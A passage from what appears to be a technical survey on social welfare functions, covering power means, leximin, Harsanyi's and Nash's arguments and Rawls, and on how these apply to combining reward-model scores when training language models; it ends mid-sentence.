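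Further axioms narrow the range of exponents, but some of them conflict. If every gain must count, even when someone has a utility of zero, only positive exponents remain. If welfare must fall to zero as any one person's utility does, only exponents of 0 or less remain, so no exponent meets both conditions. If welfare must stay bounded however much one person gains, only negative exponents remain. With utilities of 1, 1 and c, for example, the harmonic mean never exceeds 1.5, but the geometric mean grows without limit as c does. Choosing among these conditions takes a moral argument about the exponent, because the five basic axioms are compatible with each of them.

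### The minimum and leximin

The minimum is a limit of the power means, but it doesn't meet all the axioms that lead to them. It violates monotonicity, because raising (1, 2, 2) to (1, 9, 9) leaves it at 1. It also violates separability. Suppose persons 1 and 2 can have either 2 and 10 or 5 and 5. The minimum is higher for the equal option when person 3 has 10, but it is 1 for both options when person 3 has 1.

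Leximin fixes both faults. It compares the worst-off people first, then the next-worst-off if they are tied, and so on until it finds a difference. It therefore ranks (1, 9, 9) above (1, 2, 2). Blackorby and Bossert show that leximin meets all their axioms except continuity. For every positive ε, leximin ranks (1 + ε, 2, 2) above (1, 9, 9), but the ranking reverses when ε is zero. No formula that assigns a single number to every possible outcome can reproduce leximin, which makes it awkward to use as a training reward.

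As p falls, the values of the power means approach the minimum, and their ranking of any two fixed outcomes matches leximin once p is low enough. For example, all finite exponents rank (1, 9, 9) above (1, 2, 2), and those below about −5.3 rank (1.01, 2, 2) above (1, 9, 9). The exponent must be lower when the difference between the worst-off people is smaller.

### Separability and relative position

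Someone who cares about relative position has a reason to doubt separability. Suppose two people in a society of 100 can have either 5 each or 4 and 7. If the other 98 all have 5, the first option makes everyone equal, but if they range from 1 to 10, the choice barely changes how unequal the society is. An egalitarian might therefore choose 5 each in the first case and the larger total, 4 and 7, in the second. Separability forbids this because the choice doesn't affect the other 98 people.

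One reply is to include relative position in the utilities. If a person at 4 suffers from living among people at 5, that suffering lowers the person's utility, and separability applies to the corrected numbers. This works only when inequality is bad for someone, so anyone who thinks inequality is bad even if nobody minds it should reject separability.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, note that under separability it matters little who belongs to the society, as long as everyone with an interest in the choice is included. In practice, a developer comparing two policies that affect only two groups of users can ignore everyone else's utilities. Without separability, the right choice may depend on people who will never encounter either policy.

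There is also a middle position. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe a weaker form of separability that applies only when all the outcomes compared keep people in the same order from worst-off to best-off. With scale independence and the transfer principle, it leads to formulas such as

(λ_1 u_(1)^p + ... + λ_n u_(n)^p)^(1/p)

where u_(1) is the lowest utility, u_(2) the next lowest, and so on, and the weights λ never increase from one rank to the next. This keeps the power mean's sensitivity to ratios and adds a concern for rank.

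### The source of a meaningful zero

Scale independence concerns ratios between scores, which are meaningful only if the scores have a meaningful zero. Moving the zero can reverse a ranking, as happened with the geometric mean when we added 2 points to every score.

Some quantities, such as amounts of food or income, have a natural candidate for zero because nobody can have less than none. d'Aspremont and Gevers mention measuring from a worst alternative, possibly one that could never occur. In bargaining theory, zero is what each person gets if there is no agreement. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, considers an independent norm, such as the level of well-being above which adding a person to the population is an improvement. These zeros can be far apart. Someone may be well above the worst possible life and still be no better off than without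 an agreement, so anyone using a power mean has to justify their choice of zero.

Even with the zero settled, the scale axiom assumes more than it may seem to. Multiplying every utility by ten could be a change of units, like going from a 10-point scale to a 100-point scale, or it could mean that everyone is ten times as well off. The rule based on 1 + u_i, which violated the axiom above, gives the same rankings after a change of units if the 1 changes too. On the 100-point scale it becomes 10 + u_i and still ranks (10, 90) above (20, 50), by 2,000 to 1,800. The axiom excludes any fixed level above zero with special importance, such as a poverty line. Someone who thinks inequality matters more among people in need than among people who all live well has a reason to reject the axiom.

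### Adding a constant instead of rescaling

Suppose that zero is arbitrary but the unit is not. The natural replacement for scale independence is that adding the same constant to every utility leave the ranking unchanged:

W(u) ≥ W(v) implies W(u_1 + c, ..., u_n + c) ≥ W(v_1 + c, ..., v_n + c)

The other four axioms still give a sum of transformed utilities, now with the condition

f′(a + c)/f′(b + c) = f′(a)/f′(b)

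Setting b = 0 and writing g(a) for f′(a)/f′(0) gives g(a + c) = g(a) × g(c). The continuous positive solutions are exponentials. With the transfer principle, this leaves

f(u) = −e^(−ku) for some k > 0

and the plain sum, which is the limiting case as k goes to 0. These rules form the Kolm–Pollak family, after the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak. They accept negative utilities, which is useful for reward models because their scores have no natural zero. The equal utility level that is just as good as u is now

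−(1/k) × log((e^(−ku_1) + ... + e^(−ku_n))/n)

which is the soft minimum. As k grows, it approaches the minimum.

Under a Kolm–Pollak rule, the exchange rate between two people depends on the difference between their utilities instead of the ratio. The table shows how much a small gain for the worse-off person is worth, in units of the better-off person's utility:

| Utilities | Geometric mean | Kolm–Pollak, k = 0.25 |
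|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 9 | 7.4 |
| 11 and 19 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 and 18 | 9 | 54.6 |

The ordinary sum is the only rule that satisfies the other four axioms and is independent of both a common scale and a common added constant. This is because an exchange rate that depends only on the ratio and also only on the difference must be constant, and symmetry makes it 1.

### What can be compared between people

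The choice between these families depends on which facts about utility are meaningful. The economist Amartya Sen made this question central to the field in a 1970 book. Sen lists the changes to the utility numbers that preserve every meaningful fact, then requires that none of them alter the ranking. For instance, if only differences in temperature mattered, a rule should give the same ranking in Celsius and in kelvins.

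The table below combines results from surveys by Roberts and by d'Aspremont and Gevers. It assumes at least three people, and that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's utilities in those two outcomes. It also assumes monotonicity, symmetry, continuity and separability, apart from the exceptions already noted for the minimum and leximin. In the table, a and b are constants, b is positive, and a subscript i means the constant can differ from person to person.

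| Meaningful comparisons | Changes that must not matter | Permitted rule | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own preference order | A different increasing function for each person | None | None |
| Each person's own gains and losses | a_i + b_i u_i | None | None |
| Levels between people | The same increasing function for everyone | Minimum or leximin | −∞, as a limit |
| Gains and losses between people | a_i + b u_i | Sum | 1 |
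| Levels, gains and losses between people | a + b u_i | Sum | 1 |
| Each person's own ratios | b_i u_i | Product | 0 |
| Ratios between people | b u_i | Any power mean | Any p |

The first row reflects Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem. Sen showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't help if there is no way to compare people. A ranking of two outcomes uses only two numbers per person. Because each person's zero and unit can be chosen freely, those numbers can be turned into any other two in the same order, which removes any information about the strength of the preference.

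When only levels are comparable, we can say that one person is worse off than another but not that one gains more than another loses. Roberts reports that, with symmetry, welfare must then follow the utility at one fixed rank, such as the lowest or the second lowest. Adding a mild condition against favoring the better-off selects the lowest. When only gains and losses are comparable, each person's zero is arbitrary, so trade-offs can't depend on how well off anyone is, which leads to the sum of utilities.

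Economists often regard the ability to compare people's utility levels, gains and losses as rich information, but Roberts shows that it permits few ways of combining utilities. Suppose (10, 10) is exactly as good as (8, 14). Halving every utility and adding 5 turns these into (10, 10) and (9, 12), and doubling every utility and subtracting 10 turns them into (10, 10) and (6, 18). All four outcomes must therefore be equally good. The better-off person has to gain two units for each unit the worse-off person loses, whether the gap is small or large. A Gini function can keep such a rate constant, but the only power means that can are the average and the minimum. Separability excludes the remaining Gini functions and continuity excludes leximin, which leaves only the sum.

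Ranking outcomes by the product of people's utilities doesn't require a common unit, though it does require a meaningful zero for each person. Multiplying one person's utilities by 10 multiplies the product by 10 in every outcome, so the ranking doesn't change. The same rescaling can reverse a ranking by the average. For example, the average ranks (1, 9) above (2, 5), but once person 1's utilities are multiplied by 10, it ranks (20, 5) above (10, 9).

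An exponent such as 0.5 or −1 requires both a common unit and a common zero. The philosopher Nebel calls this kind of ratio scale the strongest on which anyone could plausibly measure welfare, so the full range of power means is available only under the theory's most demanding assumption about measurement. Berdoz and Wattenhofer write that the power mean covers all the possible cases under some small technical assumptions. These must include separability or something close to it, because otherwise the Gini functions also qualify when levels, gains and losses are comparable, and separability is as much a moral assumption as a technical one.

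Roberts also distinguishes meaningless comparisons from meaningful ones that are unavailable. If no fact determines where zero lies, a ranking shouldn't depend on where we put it. If such a fact exists but nobody has measured it, the table gives no reason to ignore it, and it may be better to estimate it.

### Losses and malfare

Machine learning systems often minimize losses, such as error rates, rather than maximizing utilities. Cousins applies the same axioms to losses and calls the combined result malfare. Because lower malfare is better, the transfer principle reverses, so moving some loss from a worse-off group to a better-off one must not increase malfare. This requires p to be at least 1.

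Minimizing malfare isn't equivalent to maximizing welfare, as the earlier example of subtracting losses from 10 showed. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 1% for one group and 2% for another. Under the quadratic mean of the error rates (p = 2), a small improvement for the second group is worth twice the same improvement for the first, because its error rate is twice as high. Under the geometric mean of the accuracies, 99% and 98%, it is worth only about 1.01 times as much. The results differ because error rates are measured from the best possible result and accuracies from the worst, which changes the ratio between the groups. Some losses, such as squared error, have no upper limit, so they can't be converted to welfare by subtracting them from a maximum.

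Malfare is also easier to estimate than welfare. For any exponent p of at least 1, the error in malfare is no larger than the largest error in any group's average loss. With five groups, losses between 0 and 1, and 10,000 samples per group, the error is below about 0.016 with at least 95% probability, according to a bound that Cousins derives. Welfare functions have no such uniform guarantee, and Cousins's 2023 paper finds that the difficulty of estimating them can grow exponentially when p is close to 0 or some group has a very small weight.

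Reciprocals convert exactly between the two, but they change which transfers count as fair. Suppose two people wait either 2 and 8 hours or 5 hours each for a job to finish. The total wait is the same, so under the transfer principle for losses the equal waits must rank at least as good as the unequal ones. Expressed as jobs per hour, the outcomes are (0.5, 0.125) and (0.2, 0.2), and the geometric mean is higher for the unequal one, at 0.25 compared with 0.2. The geometric mean, which is the power mean with exponent 0, therefore satisfies the transfer principle for speeds but violates it for waiting times. Only exponents of −1 or lower on the speeds satisfy it for both. Cousins also sets such nonlinear conversions aside for a statistical reason, because the average of the converted losses generally differs from the conversion of the average loss, so an unbiased estimate of one gives a biased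 estimate of the other.

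## Arguments for the average, the product and the worst-off

The axioms don't determine the exponent, so choosing one requires other arguments. The best-known arguments favor the average (p = 1), the product of people's utilities (p = 0) and the utility of the worst-off person (p → −∞). These three can recommend very different choices. Suppose a clinic has 11 hours of therapy to divide between Ann and Bob, who both start at a well-being of zero. Each hour adds 1 unit to Ann's well-being or 10 units to Bob's.

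| Rule | Hours for Ann | Hours for Bob | Ann's well-being | Bob's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 11 | 0 | 110 |
| Product | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 55 |
| Minimum | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Maximizing the average gives every hour to the person who benefits most from it, while maximizing the minimum gives most of the hours to the person who benefits least. Maximizing the product splits the hours evenly, and would do so even if Bob gained 1,000 units per hour.

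### Harsanyi's argument for the average

The economist John Harsanyi published the most influential argument for adding up utilities in 1955. It starts from choices between gambles and has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory, so a gamble is worth the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
- The moral ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory too.
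- If a gamble is at least as good for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, where "ex ante" means before chance resolves.

Gambles also supply the unit of utility. We can give Ann's worst outcome a utility of 0 and her best a utility of 1. An outcome then has a utility of 0.6 if it is exactly as good for her as a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst.

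Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little more than a comparison of two coin tosses. Let W(a, b) be the moral value of an outcome in which Ann has utility a and Bob has utility b, with W(0, 0) = 0. In one toss, heads gives Ann a and Bob b, while tails gives both of them 0. In the other, heads gives Ann a and Bob 0, while tails gives Ann 0 and Bob b. Ann has an even chance of a or 0 either way, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. Since the tosses are equally good for each of them, the Pareto principle makes them equally good overall:

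½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b)

It follows that W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). And because utility a is as good for Ann as a chance a of the best outcome, W(a, 0) is a times W(1, 0). The same holds for Bob, so

W(a, b) = w_A × a + w_B × b

where w_A = W(1, 0) and w_B = W(0, 1) are positive weights.

Nothing so far makes the weights equal, and they change with the unit we pick for each person's utility. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, treat this as one of the main objections to reading the theorem as a defense of utilitarianism. Mongin (1994) restated the theorem in a framework that considers many possible sets of preferences, so the weights can stay the same when preferences change. Equal weights still require impartiality, meaning that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being. This assumes we can compare levels between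 people.

Harsanyi had another argument that produces equal weights directly. An observer must choose between societies, with an equal chance of being each member of the chosen one. The expected utility of a society with n members is then (u_1 + ... + u_n)/n, the ordinary average. But the observer has to judge what it would be like to be Ann, with Ann's tastes, and compare that with being Bob, with Bob's tastes. Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone has enough empathy to do this.

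The two coin tosses also show where someone who cares about equality should object. In one toss, Ann and Bob either both do well or both do badly, while in the other, one of them always ends up with nothing. Anyone who thinks this difference matters in itself has to reject the Pareto principle for gambles, because each person's own prospects are the same in both tosses.

The principle is also doubtful when people disagree about the facts. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a project gives one person 20 and the other −10 in one state of the world, and the reverse in the other state. Each person thinks the state that favors them is 60% likely, so both expect to gain 8 and support the project, but only because at least one is wrong about the probabilities. When people's utilities and probabilities both differ, Harsanyi's premises generally contradict one another.

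### Sen's objection: utility may not measure well-being

Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities that describe people's choices between gambles. Amartya Sen objected that these utilities need not measure how well off people are. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, adding up utilities ranks outcomes by the power mean of well-being with p = 0.5.

An attitude to risk therefore determines an exponent. Take an even chance of a well-being of 1 or 9, and ask what certain level would be equally good. If the attitude to risk depends only on the ratios between levels, the answer settles everything:

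| Equally good certain level | Utility of well-being w | Exponent for well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | w | 1 |
| 4 | √w | 0.5 |
| 3 | log w | 0 |
| 1.8 | −1/w | −1 |

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point and argue that the theorem remains important because it ties the right attitude to inequality to the right attitude to risk. To reach p = 1 for well-being, we must also assume that a gamble is worth its expected well-being to the person who takes it. A coin toss that either doubles a person's well-being or reduces it to zero would then be exactly as good for them as no toss, which is hard to believe. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend the assumption by arguing that, given impartiality, the theorem implies that everyone must have the same utility function. There must then be a single correct attitude to risk, and neutrality is the least arbitrary candidate. But someone who finds it hard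 to believe that everyone should have the same attitude to risk could equally take this as a reason to doubt the premises.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives a different reply. Sen's objection assumes that well-being has a scale independent of gambles. Greaves argues that the word "well-being" was never that precise. A box "twice the size" of another could be twice as long or have twice the volume, and "twice as well off" may be just as unsettled. If so, we can measure well-being by gambles, and the average follows.

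This reply helps only if the scores come from gambles, and reward model scores do not. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) takes the population's average utility as the target for training language models and cites Harsanyi's theorem in support. In one of its examples, an option is slightly better than the alternative for most users and much worse for the rest. If 70% gain 1 point and 30% lose 10, the average change is −2.3. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a loss of 10 points means only that the user would pick the option about once in 22,000 comparisons. Someone can be that consistent about a trivial matter, such as a spelling convention. Averaging these scores is reasonable if consistent choices indicate high stakes, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't show that they do.

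### Diamond's objection: a fair chance

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the premise that the moral ranking follows expected utility theory. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) illustrates the problem with a single donated kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who have equal claims to it. The doctor can give it to Ann or toss a coin. If the kidney is worth 1 to whoever receives it, total utility is 1 either way, so Harsanyi's rule ranks the two options equally. But many people think the coin toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

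One reply is to count fairness as part of the outcome. If losing a fair toss leaves Bob at 0.1 instead of 0, because nobody passed him over, each result of the toss totals 1.1 instead of 1, so the toss has the higher sum of utilities. Bradley and Stefánsson grant that this restores consistency, but add that someone still has to say how to redescribe the outcomes and whether any redescription avoids contradictions. They also consider a theory in which chances have value of their own. If a 50% chance of getting the kidney is worth 0.6 to each patient, the toss is worth 1.2 in total.

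Harsanyi replied that an official lottery adds nothing, because accidents of birth and personal history already act as a natural lottery that decides who is in which position. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, answer that a toss has value only while the claims are balanced, and that an earlier natural lottery may already have settled them. This also means the doctor would not have to keep tossing forever, because once Ann has won a fair toss, she and Bob no longer have equal claims.

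Diamond's example, often presented as an objection to the average, applies to any theory that values each outcome without regard to its chance and then combines those values. As Bradley and Stefánsson point out, no such theory can favor the toss. The expected minimum fails in the same way as the expected average.

### The product and the choice of zero

The argument for the product began with bargaining. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can either reach an agreement or end up with fixed utilities d_1 and d_2. Nash's solution is the agreement that makes the product of their gains as large as possible:

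(u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2)

Maximizing the product of the two people's gains follows from four conditions. No other agreement may be better for one person without being worse for the other. If the two people's situations are identical, they must gain equally. Changing the zero or the unit of either person's utility must not affect the choice. Removing agreements that the two people didn't choose must not affect it either.

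We can show that these conditions lead to the product by choosing each person's zero and unit so that disagreement gives (0, 0) and the agreement with the highest product gives (1, 1). If lotteries between agreements are allowed, no available agreement can have a total above 2, since a small step from (1, 1) toward it would raise the product. If every pair with a total of at most 2 were available, the problem would be symmetric between the two people, so they should choose (1, 1). Removing the pairs that are not actually available does not change that choice.

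As with the plain product, nobody's unit matters, because multiplying one person's utilities by c also multiplies their disagreement utility by c:

(c u_1 − c d_1) × (u_2 − d_2) = c × (u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2)

Adding a constant to someone's utilities doesn't matter either, because it cancels in the subtraction. The rule therefore doesn't require comparing utilities between people. No acceptable rule can compare two outcomes using only each person's gains and losses between them, but Nash avoids this problem by using another outcome, disagreement, as a fixed reference point.

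In 1979 the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended the idea from two bargainers to a ranking of outcomes for a whole society. Their axioms resemble Arrow's but add a reference outcome that is among the worst imaginable for everyone. Kaneko and Nakamura rank outcomes by the product of people's gains over this reference outcome, an approach now known as Nash welfare.

The division that maximizes the product depends on the reference outcome, so choosing that outcome is a moral decision. Suppose Ann and Bob can divide 100 units of utility however they like. If both would have 0 without an agreement, the product is highest when each gets 50. If Ann would have 40 and Bob 0, the product (u_A − 40) × u_B is highest when Ann gets 70 and Bob gets 30. That may be a good prediction of how they would bargain, but as a moral rule it rewards Ann for an advantage that may be unfair. Measuring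 from a worst imaginable outcome avoids this, provided people can agree on what that outcome is and how far above it everyone is.

Once we set the zero and drop the subtraction from the formula, adding a constant to the utilities can again reverse a ranking. *Scale invariance versus translation variance in Nash bargaining problem* (2011) therefore allows us to rescale utilities but not to shift them.

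Another reason to be careful about using a bargaining rule as a standard of fairness is that it can give someone less simply because they are more cautious. Suppose Ann and Bob divide $100, and neither gets anything if they disagree. Ann's utility equals the money she gets, while Bob dislikes risk, so his utility is the square root of the money he gets. The product of their utilities is highest when Ann gets about $67 and Bob about $33.

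A supporter of the product can reply that we rarely know how one person's unit of utility compares with another's, so a rule that doesn't need this information is safer. But in the therapy example, we knew that each hour would help Bob ten times as much. The product doesn't use this information, which is a strength or a weakness depending on how far we trust such comparisons.

### The worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also imagined people choosing principles without knowing their place in society. His choosers have no basis for assigning probabilities, whereas Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being anyone. Some principles would guarantee them an acceptable minimum, while others might leave them with a life they could not accept. Rawls argued that under these conditions it is rational to choose the option whose worst result is best.

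Harsanyi replied that nobody could live by this rule. A person in New York would have to turn down a much better job in Chicago because the plane might crash. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also reject Rawls's ban on probabilities. They argue that it rests on the mistaken idea that using probabilities requires treating unknown possibilities as equally likely. An observer who used probabilities and strongly disliked risk would arrive at a very negative exponent, but not at the minimum itself.

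Rawls's difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. It compares people's shares of social primary goods rather than their utilities. These goods, such as income, wealth and positions of authority, are things people need whatever their aims in life, so someone with expensive tastes has no special claim to resources. The principle applies to representative members of social groups over a whole life, and equal basic liberties take priority over it. Rawls's argument therefore gives little support to maximizing the minimum of people's utilities, a rule that could let one user who is dissatisfied with every answer control the whole choice.

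A more direct argument comes from the economist Peter Hammond, who proposed an equity axiom in 1976. Suppose two outcomes differ only for persons i and j, and i is worse off than j in both. Then the outcome that is better for i must be at least as good overall. In symbols, if everyone else has the same utility in u and v, then

v_i < u_i < u_j < v_j implies u ≽ v

Unlike the Pigou–Dalton principle, Hammond's axiom applies however small the worse-off person's gain is. Raising one person from 1 to 1.01 justifies lowering another from 100 to 2. Together with symmetry and the requirement that every gain count, the axiom leads to leximin, which compares the worst-off first and, if they are tied, the next worst-off, and so on.

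The axiom mentions only two people, which may make it look modest. But it can be applied repeatedly:

(1, 100, 100, 100) → (1.01, 2, 100, 100) → (1.02, 2, 2, 100) → (1.03, 2, 2, 2)

Each step is at least as good as the last, so the final outcome is at least as good as the first. With smaller steps, a gain of 0.01 for one person can justify the same loss for a million others. This is the most serious objection to giving the worst-off absolute priority.

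Rawls replied that the difference principle isn't meant for such abstract cases. It governs a society's basic institutions, where the prospects of different groups usually rise and fall together. That is a reasonable defense of the principle in its intended use, but not of applying the minimum to an arbitrary list of options. An optimizer searching through thousands of answers may well find one that raises the lowest score slightly and lowers all the others.

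A finite exponent limits the losses that a small gain for the worst-off person can outweigh. With p = −5, raising one person from 1 to 1.01 outweighs one other person's fall from 100 to 2, but not two such falls. However, every finite exponent violates Hammond's axiom, because a small enough gain for the worse-off person does not outweigh the other's loss.

### Atkinson's inequality aversion and the leaky bucket

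Exponents between 1 and −∞ suit people who think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that its size and the number of recipients matter too. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. Atkinson's measure of inequality aversion, 1 − p, determines how much more a benefit matters when its recipient is worse off.

The economist Arthur Okun suggested a way to find out where someone stands. Imagine carrying money from a rich person to a poor one in a leaky bucket, and ask how much may leak out before the transfer stops being worthwhile. For a small transfer, the share that must arrive is 1 divided by the power mean's exchange rate between the two people:

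(poor person's level / rich person's level)^(1−p)

For people at 10 and 40, this gives:

| Inequality aversion | Exponent p | Share that must arrive | Largest acceptable leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | −1 | 6.25% | 93.75% |

We can also infer the exponent from a person's answer. Someone who accepts a leak of up to 60% has an inequality aversion of log(1/0.4)/log 4, or about 0.66, which means an exponent of about 0.34. For people at 10 and 20, the same exponent allows a leak of only 37%. If the person again accepts up to 60%, no single power mean fits both answers. They may care more about who is worse off than about the ratio between the two.

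The exponent can also depend on whether the bucket carries income or well-being, because an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person. Atkinson studied incomes. Suppose well-being is the square root of income and the right exponent for well-being is 0.5. The rule then adds up income^0.25, so the exponent for income is 0.25, and the acceptable leak when moving money from someone with an income of 40 to someone with 10 is 65%. Someone who inferred the exponent from that leak and applied it to well-being would give low scores too much weight, because they would count the declining value of money twice.

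### Combining before or after chance resolves

Diamond's coin toss shows what is at stake in the order of averaging, which matters for every exponent except 1. Economists call it ex post, or after chance resolves, to combine people's utilities within each outcome first, and ex ante to combine their expected utilities. For an indivisible good worth 1, the minimum gives:

| Option | Combine after chance | Combine before chance |
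|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0 | 0.5 |
| Certain utility of 0.5 for both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whoever loses the toss has a utility of 0, so the minimum is 0 in each outcome, and combining after chance treats a fair toss as no better than favoritism. Before the toss, Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5, and combining before chance treats the toss as no worse than certain equality. The geometric mean gives the same six values.

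Applying the power mean after the outcome of chance is known can also lead to a choice that everyone expects to be worse. Mongin and Pivato compare two coin tosses, each deciding which of two people gets the larger amount. The amounts are 9 and 81 in the first toss, and 25 and 64 in the second. Each person expects 45 from the first and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. With p = 0.5, however, the power mean is 36 for either outcome of the first toss and 42.25 for either outcome of the second, so the second toss ranks higher.

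A different problem with combining before chance is that the planner may want to abandon the plan halfway through. Epstein and Segal give an example with an indivisible unit of health worth 10 and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3. The best plan by the product of expected utilities is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that both expect 7. If Ann wins the toss, the product of actual utilities is 12 × 2 = 24 under the plan, but it would be 10 × 3 = 30 if Bob got all the money. A planner who recalculates after the toss will therefore break the promise to Ann. If Ann and Bob had known that the loser would get all the money, each would have expected only 6.5.

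In Epstein and Segal's solution, the planner remembers the chance that Bob had. After Ann's win, they replace the product u_A u_B with u_A u_B + 12u_A + 2u_B, which favors the original plan by 172 to 156. Fair chances therefore count only if the method of combining utilities uses what might have happened as well as the final utilities.

There are still good reasons to combine people's utilities after chance has played out. Mongin and Pivato report a result by the economist Marc Fleurbaey that requires respect for unanimous preferences only when there is no risk or when everyone shares the same risk. It also requires that an option with a better outcome in every state of the world be better overall. These requirements lead to finding, for each outcome, the utility level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then taking the expected value of that level. For power means, this is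 the expected power mean that Berdoz and Wattenhofer use in their definition of an aligned agent. In practice, using this approach tends to mean spending more on preventing disasters, such as pandemics, that threaten everyone with a small probability but hurt a few people very badly when they happen.

With the minimum, a mixture that gives both values positive weight ranks certain equality first, the coin toss second and favoritism last, which is probably how most people would rank them.

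The same choice arises when a language model serves two groups. Suppose it can give one answer with utilities (1, 0), another with (0, 1) and a compromise with (0.3, 0.3). If a developer scores each answer by the lower of its two utilities, the compromise wins and each group gets 0.3. Alternating between the other two answers scores 0, even though it gives each group 0.5 on average. If the developer instead averages each group's utility over many answers and then takes the lower average, alternating wins.

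Scoring each answer separately can never reward variety, because the expected score of a mixture can't exceed that of its best answer. Combining each group's expected results can reward variety, but then an answer's score depends on the other answers in the mixture. With two groups, another answer that favors the first is worth little if most answers already do so, and a lot if most favor the second.

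Kim and colleagues advise averaging first when a policy runs many times. This advice suits people who each receive many answers, but it can mislead when a group consists of many people who each ask only one question. The group's average of 0.5 then means that half of its members got a perfect answer and the other half got nothing.

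## Reward scores that can be negative

Power means need positive scores and, for most exponents, a meaningful zero. Reward models supply neither.

Suppose two members of an ensemble score an answer 2 and −3. The geometric mean requires the logarithm of a negative number, and p = 0.5 requires its square root. Some other exponents return a number, but a useless one. With p = 2, the −3 counts as much as a 3 would, and the result is 2.55. With p = −1, the reciprocals 1/2 and −1/3 average 1/12, so the mean is 12, far above both scores.

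Adding 10 to every score would make them positive, but it would also have a hidden effect similar to changing the exponent, because a larger constant moves a power mean closer to the ordinary average.

### Each reward model has its own zero

Negative numbers are the smaller problem. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out, a reward model's arbitrary zero can also differ from prompt to prompt. If r(x, y) is a reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, then

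r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

predicts exactly the same human choices, whatever the constant C(x) is. Two members of an ensemble can end up with different constants for the same prompt, and the minimum and the median across members are then meaningless. In this example, the second model's constant rises by 5:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 |
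| Model 2 with 5 added | 5 | 8 |
| New minimum | 2 | 1 |

B has the higher minimum before the change and A has it afterwards, although neither model's comparisons have changed. The ranking also reverses when the score is the average minus half the variance. With the ordinary average, B leads by one point both before and after the change.

This is the economists' case of a shared unit with separate zeros, in which only the sum gives a ranking that doesn't depend on where the zeros are. A developer who wants a more cautious rule for an ensemble therefore has to specify how the members' zeros line up, because the comparisons don't contain that information. Adding the same constant to every member's scores for a prompt would do no harm, because it raises the minimum equally for all answers to that prompt.

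Comparisons can be missing between whole types of task, not just between prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that if annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", avoid this problem because their scores can be read as the log odds of the label. A score of zero then means a 50% chance, and Eisenstein and colleagues combine these scores without adjustment.

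### Lining up the scores

One repair is to settle the constant during training. Eisenstein and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective, which for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ is

η × (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

where η is a small positive number. Scores of 4 and 2 incur a penalty of 36η. Scores of 1 and −1 incur none, and they predict the same choice because the difference is still 2. Training thus pushes every member to put its zero halfway between the two answers in a comparison. It doesn't matter much whether those answers were good or bad, as long as all members use the same ones.

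A developer can also set the constant after training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses an ensemble of language models trained directly on comparisons. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of giving it and the starting model's. For each member of the ensemble, the method subtracts the average score of other answers to the same prompt, taken from outside that member's own share of the data, and then takes the minimum across members. An adjusted score of zero means that the answer is typical of those in the data.

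Standardization also sets the unit. Montero and colleagues sample a group of answers to a prompt, subtract the group's average from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. This helps when the rewards measure different objectives, because a correctness reward from −3 to 3 would otherwise outweigh a format reward of 0 or 1. But it also discards the size of the differences, so a reward that barely distinguishes the answers carries as much weight as one that distinguishes them sharply. For example, four answers with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 1.01 get the same standardized scores as four answers with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 10. In both cases the last answer gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58.

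*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each score with a win rate, the fraction of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that score lower, with ties counting half. An answer that outscores 90 of 100 sampled answers gets 0.9. A power mean can combine win rates directly because they lie between 0 and 1 for every reward model, and 0 always means that the answer beats none of the starting model's answers. Changing a reward model's scale, even unevenly, doesn't affect the win rates as long as the order of the answers stays the same. However, every answer that outscores all the samples gets a 1, so win rates can't be used to rank the many such answers that optimization produces.

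### Exponentiating the scores

Centered and standardized scores are still negative about half the time. The usual way to make them positive is to replace each score r by e^r, and this is less arbitrary than it looks. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a person prefers answer A to answer B are

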